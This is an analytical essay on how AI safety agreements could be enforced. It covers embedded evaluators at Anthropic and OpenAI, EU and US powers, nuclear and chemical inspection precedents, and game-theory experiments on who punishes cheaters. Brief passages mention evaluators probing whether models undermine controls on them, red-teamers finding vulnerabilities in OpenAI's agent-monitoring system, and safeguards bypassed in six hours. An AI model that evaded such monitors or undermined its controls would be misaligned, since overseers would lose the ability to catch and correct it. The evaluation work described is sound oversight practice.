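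### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary outside evaluation has progressed faster than any treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Both companies also agreed to use outside evaluators when they signed the White House accord.

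Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company may ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

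According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also tell the public what sort of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. This makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result by claiming it is secret. But METR is the only evaluator with such broad rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

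Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is also a business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has run a joint business group with the firm under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would surely prefer to keep a valuable partner.

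OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave its four assessors much narrower tasks.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards good results |
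| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. This is the most serious gap for enforcement, because finding a breach starts with comparing what a company promised with what it did.

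The assessors will also find it hard to learn things by accident. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

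Employees may still hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, a cautious employee could conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

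Outside evaluators find problems that companies miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. But neither group could order OpenAI to fix them. Evaluators that depend on invitations also have to consider whether they will be invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relations with the companies, so it offered participants a way to withdraw quietly and objected sparingly to redactions.

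The pledges have therefore improved monitoring and, at Anthropic, publication. The companies still judge breaches and impose penalties, except where a public authority has power over them.

### What public authorities can do

Being a public body doesn't by itself give an evaluator that power. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final version. The institute had no right to insist on a second test before release.

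The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which place extra duties on the most powerful models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market, and impose fines. These powers resemble the international verifier's steps, but the Commission also governs access to a market of about 450 million people.

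The Commission's power to withdraw a model is only a few months old, so there is little record of how it would use that power against a major American company. The US government has often objected to European regulation of American technology firms, and the Commission would have to weigh the danger from a model against the risk of a trade dispute. It can also do little about a model that a company trains in America and never offers in Europe.

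Illinois has taken a narrower approach with a law on outside audits of AI developers. A company can't refuse a compulsory audit, but the auditor has no power to stop a release, so a finding matters only if state officials or the public respond to it.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wrote that state transparency laws were no longer enough and called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as America's aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

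American authorities have so far used older, more general powers. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into the AI industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". A court can force a company to hand over evidence that no embedded evaluator would see, and its judgment would bind OpenAI. But lawsuits take years and start after the harm, so they can't replace the first three steps of a graded response.

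### Inspectors who depend on the Security Council

No court or commission has such power over states. The closest models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the two bodies' powers as possible precedents for AI.

The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council but can't impose sanctions itself. The OPCW has somewhat more power, because its members can suspend an offender's rights within the organisation and recommend joint measures such as sanctions. They too need the Security Council for anything compulsory, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto there.

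The OPCW also has an unusually strong right to inspect. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another. The accused state can't refuse, and the inspection may begin at 12 hours' notice. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member council (31 members) vote to stop it. In the MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection alone. In the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, however, no state requested a challenge inspection. Accusing another state harms diplomatic relations, and each member could leave it to somebody else.

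The whole system was tested in August 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria then agreed to join the treaty and give up its chemical weapons under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. The Security Council endorsed the plan and promised measures if Syria broke it. By the middle of 2014, about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

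Chemical attacks continued. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW, which found the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, joined China in vetoing sanctions in February 2017 and vetoed the renewal of the investigation that November.

The OPCW's members partly worked around this problem. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three of them. The members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues still described the case as largely unresolved because of Syria's defiance, Russia's protection and the organisation's limited powers. Syria's new rulers began working with the inspectors only after rebels overthrew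 President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Independent inspectors could therefore establish the facts, and they kept doing so after a great power tried to stop them. But they couldn't impose consequences serious enough to change the government's behaviour. The major success of 2014 came after a powerful state had threatened force and its main rival had agreed to the terms.

Iran's case shows a similar limit from the other direction. Iran accepted restrictions on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA's reports showed that Iran was complying. The IAEA could confirm Iran's compliance, but it could not keep the United States in the deal or protect Iran from the sanctions.

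### Do the powerful decide in the end?

Critics of independent bodies can point to this record and argue that a body that cannot compel compliance is only symbolic. They could add that such bodies lack money and that the best experts work for the developers. If they are right, it would be more honest to put the leading parties in charge, as the MIRI draft does.

The objection is weakest on money. Developers can pay through a compulsory levy, and philanthropy already pays for some of the work. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised around $71m in commitments in six months, which would cover most of the hypothetical $100m bill for a year.

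Expertise is a harder problem for an enforcer that develops no AI. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of AI agents. Developers have the same difficulty, so it isn't much of a reason to let them judge one another. They do know their own systems better, but an enforcer can get much of that knowledge by borrowing staff and demanding access.

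The objection is strongest on the use of force, but an agreement can reduce how often anyone has to decide to use it. The 2015 Iran deal reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so an ally's veto couldn't protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back. Russia and China couldn't block them but refused to recognise them, which limited the damage to Iran.

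An AI agreement could likewise impose an agreed penalty once an independent panel found a breach, unless a large majority voted against it. Powerful parties could still refuse to carry out the penalty, but they would have to break a promise in public, whereas a veto lets them obstruct the process without breaking any rules.

### Leaders pay, others judge

These considerations favour a mixed design. The leading developers have the money and knowledge that an independent body lacks, and they can contribute both without voting on verdicts.

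| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Paying | All four in advance, mostly A and B |
| Building tests and explaining evidence | Engineers on loan from A and B |
| Inspecting | The independent body's own staff |
| Judging a breach | A panel with no ties to any developer |
| Sanctioning | Governments and suppliers, following penalties agreed in advance |

The engineers on loan should build testing tools for the body's own inspectors to use on every developer, and should not carry out inspections themselves. If A's staff inspected D, they might pass D's secrets to A, and if they inspected A, they would be examining their future employer. Panel members should hold no shares in a developer and should wait a few years before working for one.

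Existing agencies don't exclude the leaders this completely. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that the OPCW's council reserves seats for countries with advanced chemical industries. Great powers would probably demand something similar for AI. A minority of seats is tolerable, since 13 of 35 votes can't pass or block a decision that needs a simple majority. But no member should vote on its own case or on a case against a company based in its territory.

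The panel could impose some penalties on its own. If each developer posted a bond of 1% of its annual revenue, much as Mengesha suggests, the panel would hold $600m from A, $250m from B, $100m from C and $50m from D. But it couldn't switch off a data centre, so to stop a training run against the developer's will, it would need a government to order the halt or a supplier to withhold chips or electricity. The agreement should name those parties beforehand and specify that their refusal to act is also a breach.

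## Whether the strongest party will enforce, and whether others then free-ride

An agreement can name the governments and suppliers that must penalize an offender, but a penalty usually hurts whoever imposes it too, so each party has a reason to hope that another will act. Under the ability principle, A should act because doing so would hurt it least. But A may not act, and if it does, B and C may get used to leaving enforcement to A.

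### When one sanction is enough

Imagine that D releases a dangerous model without testing it. Any one of the other three developers can force D to withdraw it by cutting off a service that D relies on. The withdrawal is worth $100m to each of A, B and C. As in the earlier example, the business lost by acting would cost A $40m and B or C $50m. Acting would therefore bring A a net gain of $60m, and B or C $50m. A developer that waits gains the full $100m if another acts, and nothing if nobody does.

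This is a volunteer's dilemma, in which one sanction is enough and a second only adds to the cost. The group gains most if A acts alone, with a total of $260m compared with $250m if B or C acts alone. Either arrangement would last once everyone expected it. If B and C are sure that A will act, each saves $50m by waiting, and if A is sure that they will wait, it gains $60m by acting and nothing otherwise.

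But the developers may have no shared expectation about who will act. Game theorists often model this as an equilibrium in which each party acts with some probability and none can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. A developer will leave its decision to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same to it. A is sure of $60m if it acts. If it waits, it gets $100m unless B and C both wait too, in which case it gets nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $60m on average if there is a 40% chance that B and C both wait. B and C have higher costs, so for each of them the chance that the other two both wait has to be 50%.

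If a, b and c are the probabilities that A, B and C wait, then:

- b × c = 0.4
- a × c = 0.5
- a × b = 0.5

Multiplying the three equations together gives (a × b × c)² = 0.1. The chance that all three wait, a × b × c, is therefore the square root of 0.1, or about 0.316. Dividing this by b × c gives a = 0.79, and dividing it by a × c gives b = 0.63, which is also the value of c. So A acts 21% of the time, B and C each act 37% of the time, and all three wait 32% of the time.

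The same steps work for any number of parties. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, give a general formula. If each party's ratio is its cost divided by its benefit, and N is the number of parties, then a party's chance of waiting is

*(product of all the ratios)^(1/(N − 1)) ÷ the party's own ratio.*

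Acting and waiting are worth the same to each developer, so its average gain equals what it would get by acting. That is $60m for A and $50m each for B and C, or $160m in total. Not knowing who will act costs the group $100m, because sometimes nobody acts and sometimes two or three developers pay for the same result.

Larger groups are more likely to have no enforcer. If each developer lost half as much by enforcing the agreement as it gained from having it enforced, the chance that nobody would enforce it would be 35% in a group of three and 46% in a group of ten.

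### Why the strongest developer acts least

A acts least often even though it has the lowest cost, which seems odd. If A's cost were also $50m, all three developers would act 29% of the time. Lowering it to $40m makes acting more attractive to A, so A will be willing to wait only if B and C act more often. B and C will do that only if they can rely on A less. The probabilities balance when A acts less than 29% of the time and B and C act more.

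Diekmann and Przepiorka doubt that people with unequal costs behave this way. The equilibrium also doesn't exist for some costs. If A's cost fell below $25m while the others' stayed at $50m, the formula would put A's chance of waiting above 100%.

He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma*, offer a different reason for doubt. They study groups with one strong member and several equally weak ones, and assume that a behaviour spreads when it does better than average. The equilibrium in which every member decides at random whether to act is unstable, because small departures from it grow. In the two outcomes that can be stable, either the strong member always acts, or it never acts and the weak members sometimes do. Which one a group reaches depends on how its members behaved at the start. The biological evidence is similarly mixed, since queens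 police egg-laying in some social insect species and workers do in others.

The table applies these outcomes to the three developers.

| Who acts | A's average gain | B's | C's | Total | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always | $60m | $100m | $100m | $260m | 0% |
| A never, B and C each half the time | $75m | $50m | $50m | $175m | 25% |
| All three leave it to chance | $60m | $50m | $50m | $160m | 32% |

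A prefers the second row to the first, although the group as a whole loses $85m there. A therefore has a reason to appear unwilling to act when an agreement is new, so that B and C learn not to count on A.

B and C can fairly cheaply persuade A to act. If each promised to pay A $8m whenever A acted, A would gain $76m by acting, slightly more than it expects from waiting (second row). B and C would each end up with $92m instead of $50m.

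An agreement could also name A as the enforcer. In a volunteer's dilemma, naming someone may be enough, because A does better by acting than by letting D go unpunished, and B and C have no reason to interfere. The agreement could even rotate the job among the three with little loss to the group. The most important thing is that everyone knows whose turn it is.

### When acting costs more than it brings

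Naming A as the enforcer isn't enough if sanctioning costs A more than A gains from it. If the costs rose to $110m for A and $120m each for B and C, while the benefit stayed at $100m each, every developer would do better by waiting, whatever the others did. Nobody would impose the sanction, even though A doing so would leave the three developers together $190m better off. Diekmann and Przepiorka call this the missing hero dilemma.

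Companies may often face this version of the problem. A sanction against D mostly protects members of the public, and A doesn't count their safety as a benefit to itself. A government that does count its citizens' safety could find the same sanction well worth imposing.

The group can still solve the problem by paying A. If B and C contributed $30m each, A would finish $50m ahead, and B and C $70m ahead. But B and C would each prefer the other to pay, so the agreement would need to collect the money before any breach.

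### Students choosing a punisher

Diekmann and Przepiorka tested these ideas on 216 students in Zurich. In each round, a computer put the students in groups of four and gave one of them the chance to steal 50 units from each of the other three. If that student stole, the three victims decided separately whether to pay to get the money back. One payment was enough to restore all three victims' money, but anyone who paid bore the full cost.

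The students played 30 rounds and changed groups after each one. In the last 15 rounds, if the victims recovered the stolen money, the thief also lost 60 units. The researchers varied the cost of recovering the money. In the unequal groups, one "strong" member's cost was 10 units lower than the others'.

| Cost of recovering 50 units | At least one victim acted | Exactly one victim acted | Students who stole when there was a penalty |
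|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for everyone | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| 25 for one victim, 35 for the others | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55 for everyone | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55 for one victim, 65 for the others | 60% | 53% | 41% |

In the experiment, the strong victim was far more likely to act than the weak ones, the opposite of the pattern in the equilibrium where every victim randomizes. With costs of 25, 35 and 35, the strong victim in that equilibrium would act only 1% of the time, and at least one victim would act about half the time. In the experiment, at least one victim acted 81% of the time.

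The strong victim faced the same cost as each victim in the matching equal group. The researchers created the inequality by making recovery more expensive for the other two victims, yet thieves were punished more often than in the equal group. The inequality seems to have helped because group members could tell whom to expect to act.

The weak victims mostly free-rode on the strong one, and in this game that was useful. When one payment is enough, second-order free-riding harms the group only if nobody acts, because a second payment would be wasted. It may still be unfair to the strong victim, who pays repeatedly while the others recover their money without paying.

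In the groups with costs of 55 and 65, the strong victim usually lost money by acting. Paying 55 units to recover 50 loses 5 units, or about six US cents. The students' willingness to accept that loss suggests that many people enjoy punishing a thief or think it right, but it is weak evidence of whether A would give up $10m.

Theft became rarer as punishment became more likely. At the observed rates, a thief facing the penalty could expect to gain about 58 units in equal groups with high costs but lose about 20 in unequal groups with low costs. Without the penalty, theft stayed common in every kind of group, because a thief who failed lost nothing by trying. D would likewise lose little by breaking an agreement that only made it withdraw its untested models.

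### When the strong punish harder

In the Zurich experiment, the strong member could punish more cheaply, but its punishment hurt the thief no more than anyone else's. A powerful developer might also be able to do more damage. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied this kind of strength in a game where players chose how much money to put into a shared fund. After seeing one another's contributions, players could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. In some groups, one of the four players did more damage than the others for each unit spent on punishment.

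Nikiforakis and colleagues thought a strong player might help or harm the group. It could deter free-riders by itself, and the others would know whom to rely on. But it would have less to fear from the others, so it might contribute less and set a bad example. Cooperation would also depend heavily on whether that one player wanted to enforce it.

Nikiforakis and colleagues compared four unequal arrangements with two equal ones. Once they accounted for the players' average punishing power, the unequal groups cooperated and earned as much as the equal ones. Strong players punished more than weak ones, contributed similar amounts and earned more. A 2007 working paper by the same team had reported that strong players contributed less, but they had dropped that finding by their 2009 version.

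The higher earnings suggest that a strong player isn't necessarily worse off for doing more of the enforcing. They also weaken the case for paying A extra in every situation. But concentrating power in one player didn't increase cooperation, so the experiment gives a group of equals no reason to create a leader.

The players in that experiment couldn't retaliate against whoever had punished them because they didn't know who it was, but AI developers usually would know. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, allowed revenge in a two-player game. They recruited 120 people to play about 50 rounds with each of two partners. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate, cheat or sit out, and could then pay one unit to punish. Punishment took four units from the partner if the punisher was strong and one if the punisher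 was weak.

The same research group later let cooperation vary. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016), 120 students chose how long to cooperate, up to five seconds a round. Whoever stopped first collected a bonus. A strong player's punishment now took six units.

| Measure of cooperation | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
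|---|---|---|
| Weak players, rounds in which they cooperated (2015) | 70% | 77% |
| Strong players, rounds in which they cooperated (2015) | 78% | 84% |
| Weak players, median seconds of cooperation (2016) | 2.51 | 3.32 |
| Strong players, median seconds of cooperation (2016) | 3.24 | 3.85 |

Strong and weak players both cooperated less with a weak partner, who could do them little harm. A leading developer might likewise take its own obligations less seriously if the other developers can do it little harm. But strong players cooperated more than weak players who faced the same kind of partner, so power didn't simply make people selfish.

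Strong players were also more willing to punish, especially when their partner was weak. In the 2015 experiment, strong players who had cooperated punished a cheating weak partner 59% of the time and a cheating strong partner 39% of the time. If developers behaved similarly, A would be more willing to act against C than against B.

Actual punishment did not help in either experiment. In the 2015 experiment, weak players who had cheated a cooperative strong partner were no more likely to cooperate in the next round if that partner punished them. When both players were strong, a player who had cheated returned to cooperation 71% of the time without punishment but only 22% of the time after it.

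In 2015, players also took revenge on strong partners who had punished them in more than a fifth of the cases where they could, although there were few such cases. Nobody took revenge on a weak punisher. Weak players also sat out 19% of rounds when their partner was strong and 12% when their partner was weak. A developer that fears A's sanctions might similarly leave the agreement.

The threat of punishment may have worked better than punishment, since players cooperated most with partners who could hurt them. That would favour giving A the power to sanction but trying to settle most cases before A uses it. But neither experiment proves that the threat was the cause, because strong and weak players could punish each other in every game.

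These results seem to conflict with those from Zurich, where the penalty sharply reduced theft, but the penalties were different. In Zurich, a punished thief lost everything it had stolen and another 60 units. In the 2016 experiment, a player who cheated and was then punished by a strong partner still finished the round one unit ahead of that partner. Bone and colleagues suggest that such a penalty won't deter people who mainly want to beat their opponent. A fine might fail to deter D for the same reason, if D could pay it and still release its model months before anyone else.

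The Zurich students also changed groups after every round, so thieves couldn't take revenge on a particular victim. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) summarizes earlier research suggesting that punishment can be worth its cost if people interact for long enough and can't avenge it. AI developers are likely to interact for long enough, but they are also likely to be able to retaliate.

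### More cooperation, less money

An experiment with one set of rules can mislead if small changes to the rules reverse the result. To avoid this, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of a shared-fund game at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 versions of the game, with 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds. Half of the versions allowed punishment, and each of these was paired with an otherwise identical version that didn't.

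In the first set of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered players' earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what they earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes everything. A second set of games gave similar results, although the fall in earnings was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment reduced earnings by 44% in one version of the game and raised them by 29% in another. In the first set, the estimates ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain.

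Whether players could talk to one another was the best predictor of whether punishment would help, about three times as useful as any other feature. The cost of punishing and the damage it did made little difference to the predictions. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. This matters for AI developers because antitrust law discourages them from talking to one another about breaches and punishment. A public body that gave them a lawful place to discuss suspected breaches might do more good than heavier fines.

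Alsobay and colleagues didn't vary how power was divided among the players, so their experiment can't settle whether A should enforce. It does give some reason to be cautious about predicting the answer. They asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results of new games, and none did better than a statistical model the researchers had built from the first set of games.

Lower earnings would also matter less in an AI agreement than in the game, because much of the benefit of careful AI development goes to the public, whereas the players received all the benefits of their own cooperation. Punishment that made developers slightly poorer but considerably more careful could still leave everyone else better off.

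### What small allies pay

Countries in military alliances have faced a similar problem for decades. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) thought that each country's own interests could explain why the smaller members of NATO spent a smaller share of their income on defence. Some people instead attributed the difference to American moral superiority.

Their reasoning also applies to inspectors. In this example, each inspection team costs $10m, and extra teams bring smaller and smaller benefits.

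| Inspection team | Value to A | Value to B | Value to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $32m | $16m | $48m |
| Second | $18m | $9m | $27m |
| Third | $12m | $6m | $18m |
| Fourth | $8m | $4m | $12m |

On its own, B would pay for one team. But A will pay for three, and a fourth is then worth only $4m to B, so B pays nothing. A bears the whole cost although it gets only two-thirds of the benefit. The two also end up with too few inspectors, since a fourth team would be worth $12m to them together.

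This is an extreme case. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that the burden becomes less lopsided once a large member's spending cuts into other things it wants. They still expect large members to pay more than their share and alliances to provide too little defence.

Free-riding does more harm in funding inspections than in the volunteer's dilemma. If B waits for A to cut off D, the group still gets the whole benefit as long as A acts, but if B waits for A to hire inspectors, nobody hires the fourth team. Voluntary funding is therefore a worse idea than voluntary sanctions. A fixed formula for splitting the $100m bill would avoid much of the problem, provided someone collects the money.

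NATO's figures for 1964 roughly fit the theory. The United States spent 9% of its national income on defence, Britain 7%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14 members that Olson and Zeckhauser list, the correlation between a country's rank by size and its rank by defence burden is about 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

Portugal is the main exception. It was one of the smallest members but spent 7.7% of its income on defence while it was fighting to keep its colonies in Africa. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. A country that seems to contribute more than its share to a common effort may be paying for something it wants for itself.

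Later economists built this into the theory by separating the protection that military spending gives the whole alliance from the benefits to the country that pays. They found that the link between a country's size and its share of the burden was much weaker in later decades, as NATO came to rely less on America's nuclear deterrent alone. In 2025 Poland and the three Baltic states each spent a larger share of national income on defence than the United States did. These four countries are much closer to Russia, so their forces protect them before they protect the rest of the alliance.

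Small developers might likewise pay for enforcement if they benefited from it directly. C might fund inspections if customers trusted inspected models more, or if the inspectors also helped it protect its secrets. Olson and Zeckhauser describe another exception, in wartime. Britain didn't reduce its war effort as American forces grew between 1941 and 1944, because it wanted all the military strength it could get. Developers might also keep contributing as others did more, but only if they agreed that a catastrophe was close.

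Unpaid dues can also threaten an enforcer's independence. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that many countries, especially small ones, had not paid their full contributions to the United Nations. This raised America's share to a level they thought endangered the organisation's independence. An inspection body that relied on A for most of its money would face the same danger.

### From students to AI developers

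The experiments are most useful for showing how people coordinate. Three or four players can settle on one punisher without communicating if they all know who is strongest. The frontier AI industry is also small, and its leading developers know a good deal about one another's size.

Everyone in the Zurich experiment knew who could act most cheaply, but developers know much less about one another's costs. A's losses from cutting off D, for example, might be a trade secret. Developers might then expect the largest company, or the one with the best model, to act. If C could act more cheaply, the group might waste months waiting for A. Diekmann and Przepiorka also note that groups find it harder to coordinate without talking when several people's punishments must combine to be effective. That could easily be the case if D had other suppliers.

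The players in these experiments also knew for certain who had cheated. AI developers would often have only a suspicion, and waiting for better evidence is an easy excuse for leaving enforcement to others.

Companies also decide differently from students. A student can give up six cents out of anger, but an executive would have to persuade a board, and perhaps shareholders, to give up $10m. So the finding that the strong will punish at a loss is the least likely to carry over to companies. The calculations about self-interest may fit companies better than students, since companies have more money at stake and employ people to work out the costs.

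The biggest difference may be that A competes with D. If A won enough of D's customers to outweigh the $40m cost of cutting D off, it would act without encouragement, and the others would have to worry about false accusations rather than about free-riding. Whether the strongest developer punishes too slowly or too quickly depends largely on whether it gains from punishing its rival.

Better experiments could test this directly by giving the strongest player a share of what the punished player loses, making the evidence of cheating uncertain, and keeping each player's costs private. Researchers could also recruit people who do similar work, such as AI executives and government officials. *Norm Enforcement in Social Dilemmas* reports an experiment with police commissioners.

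In OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, the strongest party did enforce the agreement, but only after other members had free-ridden for years. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, cut its own output to support the price while other members sold more than they had agreed. By the summer of 1985 it was producing roughly a quarter of what it had in 1980. It then increased production, and the price of oil fell by more than half, which hurt honest members as well as cheats.

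The most convincing evidence would come from an AI agreement whose members recorded how they handled each suspected breach. They would need to note who noticed the breach first, who reported it, who acted, what that cost, and whether the party that acted gained customers. If A acted against distant competitors as readily as against close ones, its motives were probably not commercial. If B and C reported fewer breaches or paid less once A began to act, they would be free-riding. The White House accord can't produce such a record because it involves no mutual enforcement.

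## Whether the most capable developers can be held to the same rules

Developer A might break the agreement too. It creates 40% of the risk in the four-developer example, twice as much as D, so rules that bound only the other three would leave the largest source of risk unregulated. But if A employs most of the inspectors and has most of the leverage, B, C and D will struggle to catch it breaking the rules, and even more to punish it. A may also be more tempted to break them, since strong players in the laboratory experiments cooperated less with partners who could do them little harm.

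Someone other than A must therefore be able to penalize A enough that A would expect to lose by cheating. The penalty needed depends on how much A would gain from cheating and how likely it is to be caught.

### What it takes to deter the leader

A developer that has signed an agreement can keep the rules or secretly break them. Cheating doesn't pay when

*(chance of a fine if it cheats − chance of a fine if it complies) × fine > extra gain from cheating + cost of complying − cost of hiding the breach.*

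The right-hand side is the net gain from cheating. It adds the benefit of the breach, such as an earlier release, to the saved cost of complying, then subtracts the cost of hiding the breach. The left-hand side accounts for inspectors who wrongly fine honest developers. A developer that expects a fine either way has little reason to comply, so deterrence depends on how much more likely it is to be fined if it cheats than if it complies.

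Suppose developer A would gain $600m from a breach, save $400m in compliance costs, and spend $100m hiding the breach. Its net gain from cheating would be $900m. If inspectors fine 56% of cheats and 6% of honest developers, cheating raises the chance of a fine by 50 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $1.8bn to make cheating unprofitable.

That is the most A could owe under the EU AI Act, which caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. With the same 50-point gap, the cap is as follows.

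| Developer | Largest possible fine | Largest net gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.8bn | $900m |
| B | $750m | $375m |
| C | $300m | $150m |
| D | $150m | $75m |

American state law is far weaker. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that its maximum penalty is $1m per violation. With a 50-point gap, that penalty deters only violations with a net gain of up to $500,000, which A earns in under five minutes.

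If developers can refuse to join the agreement, there is also a limit to how large its fines can be. Suppose membership is worth $700m a year to A, because the others' restraint makes the world safer. After paying $400m to comply, A is $300m ahead, but it faces a 6% chance of a mistaken fine. If the fine were above $5bn, that risk would cost A more than $300m on average, and A would do better to stay out. The fine therefore has to be between $1.8bn and $5bn. More accurate inspections widen this range at both ends. If inspectors wrongly fined only 3% of honest developers, any fine between about $1.7bn and $10bn would work.

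These figures assume that inspectors can examine A as well as they examine anyone else. Putting A, the leader, in charge of inspections weakens the rules most for A. If most inspectors work for A, the chance of a fine when A cheats might fall to 16%, only 10 percentage points above the chance for an honest developer. A fine at the EU ceiling would then deter A from breaches worth up to $180m instead of $900m.

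### When the prize is the lead

A fine based on revenue assumes that larger companies gain more by cheating. That is reasonable if the gain is extra sales of an existing product, but the gain might instead be the lead in AI, which could be worth as much to D as to A.

Suppose a head start is worth $2bn to whichever developer gets it. To deter cheating with a 50-point gap, the fine has to exceed $4bn, which is 6.7% of A's revenue and 80% of D's. The EU ceiling allows a fine of less than half that amount for A and less than 4% of it for D. But D is less likely to win the lead by cheating, which partly makes up for its lower maximum fine. If cheating gave A a 40% chance of the head start and D a 3% chance, their expected gains would be $800m and $60m, and the ceiling would be high enough to deter both.

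But the lead could easily be worth more than $2bn. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and by the end of the month they valued the company at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A breach that raised its value by only 1% would bring its owners $13bn. Deterring that breach would take a fine of more than $26bn, and a fine of 3% of turnover would be that large only if the company's revenue were about $870bn.

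The best remedy is to take away the developer's lead instead of fining it. If a developer gains six weeks by skipping a safety test and the gap is again 50 points, a penalty of more than 12 weeks' delay means that cheating loses time on average. The same penalty works for A and D, and nobody has to estimate what the lead is worth. But the enforcer must be able to stop a company's training, and the European Commission can only keep a model off the European market.

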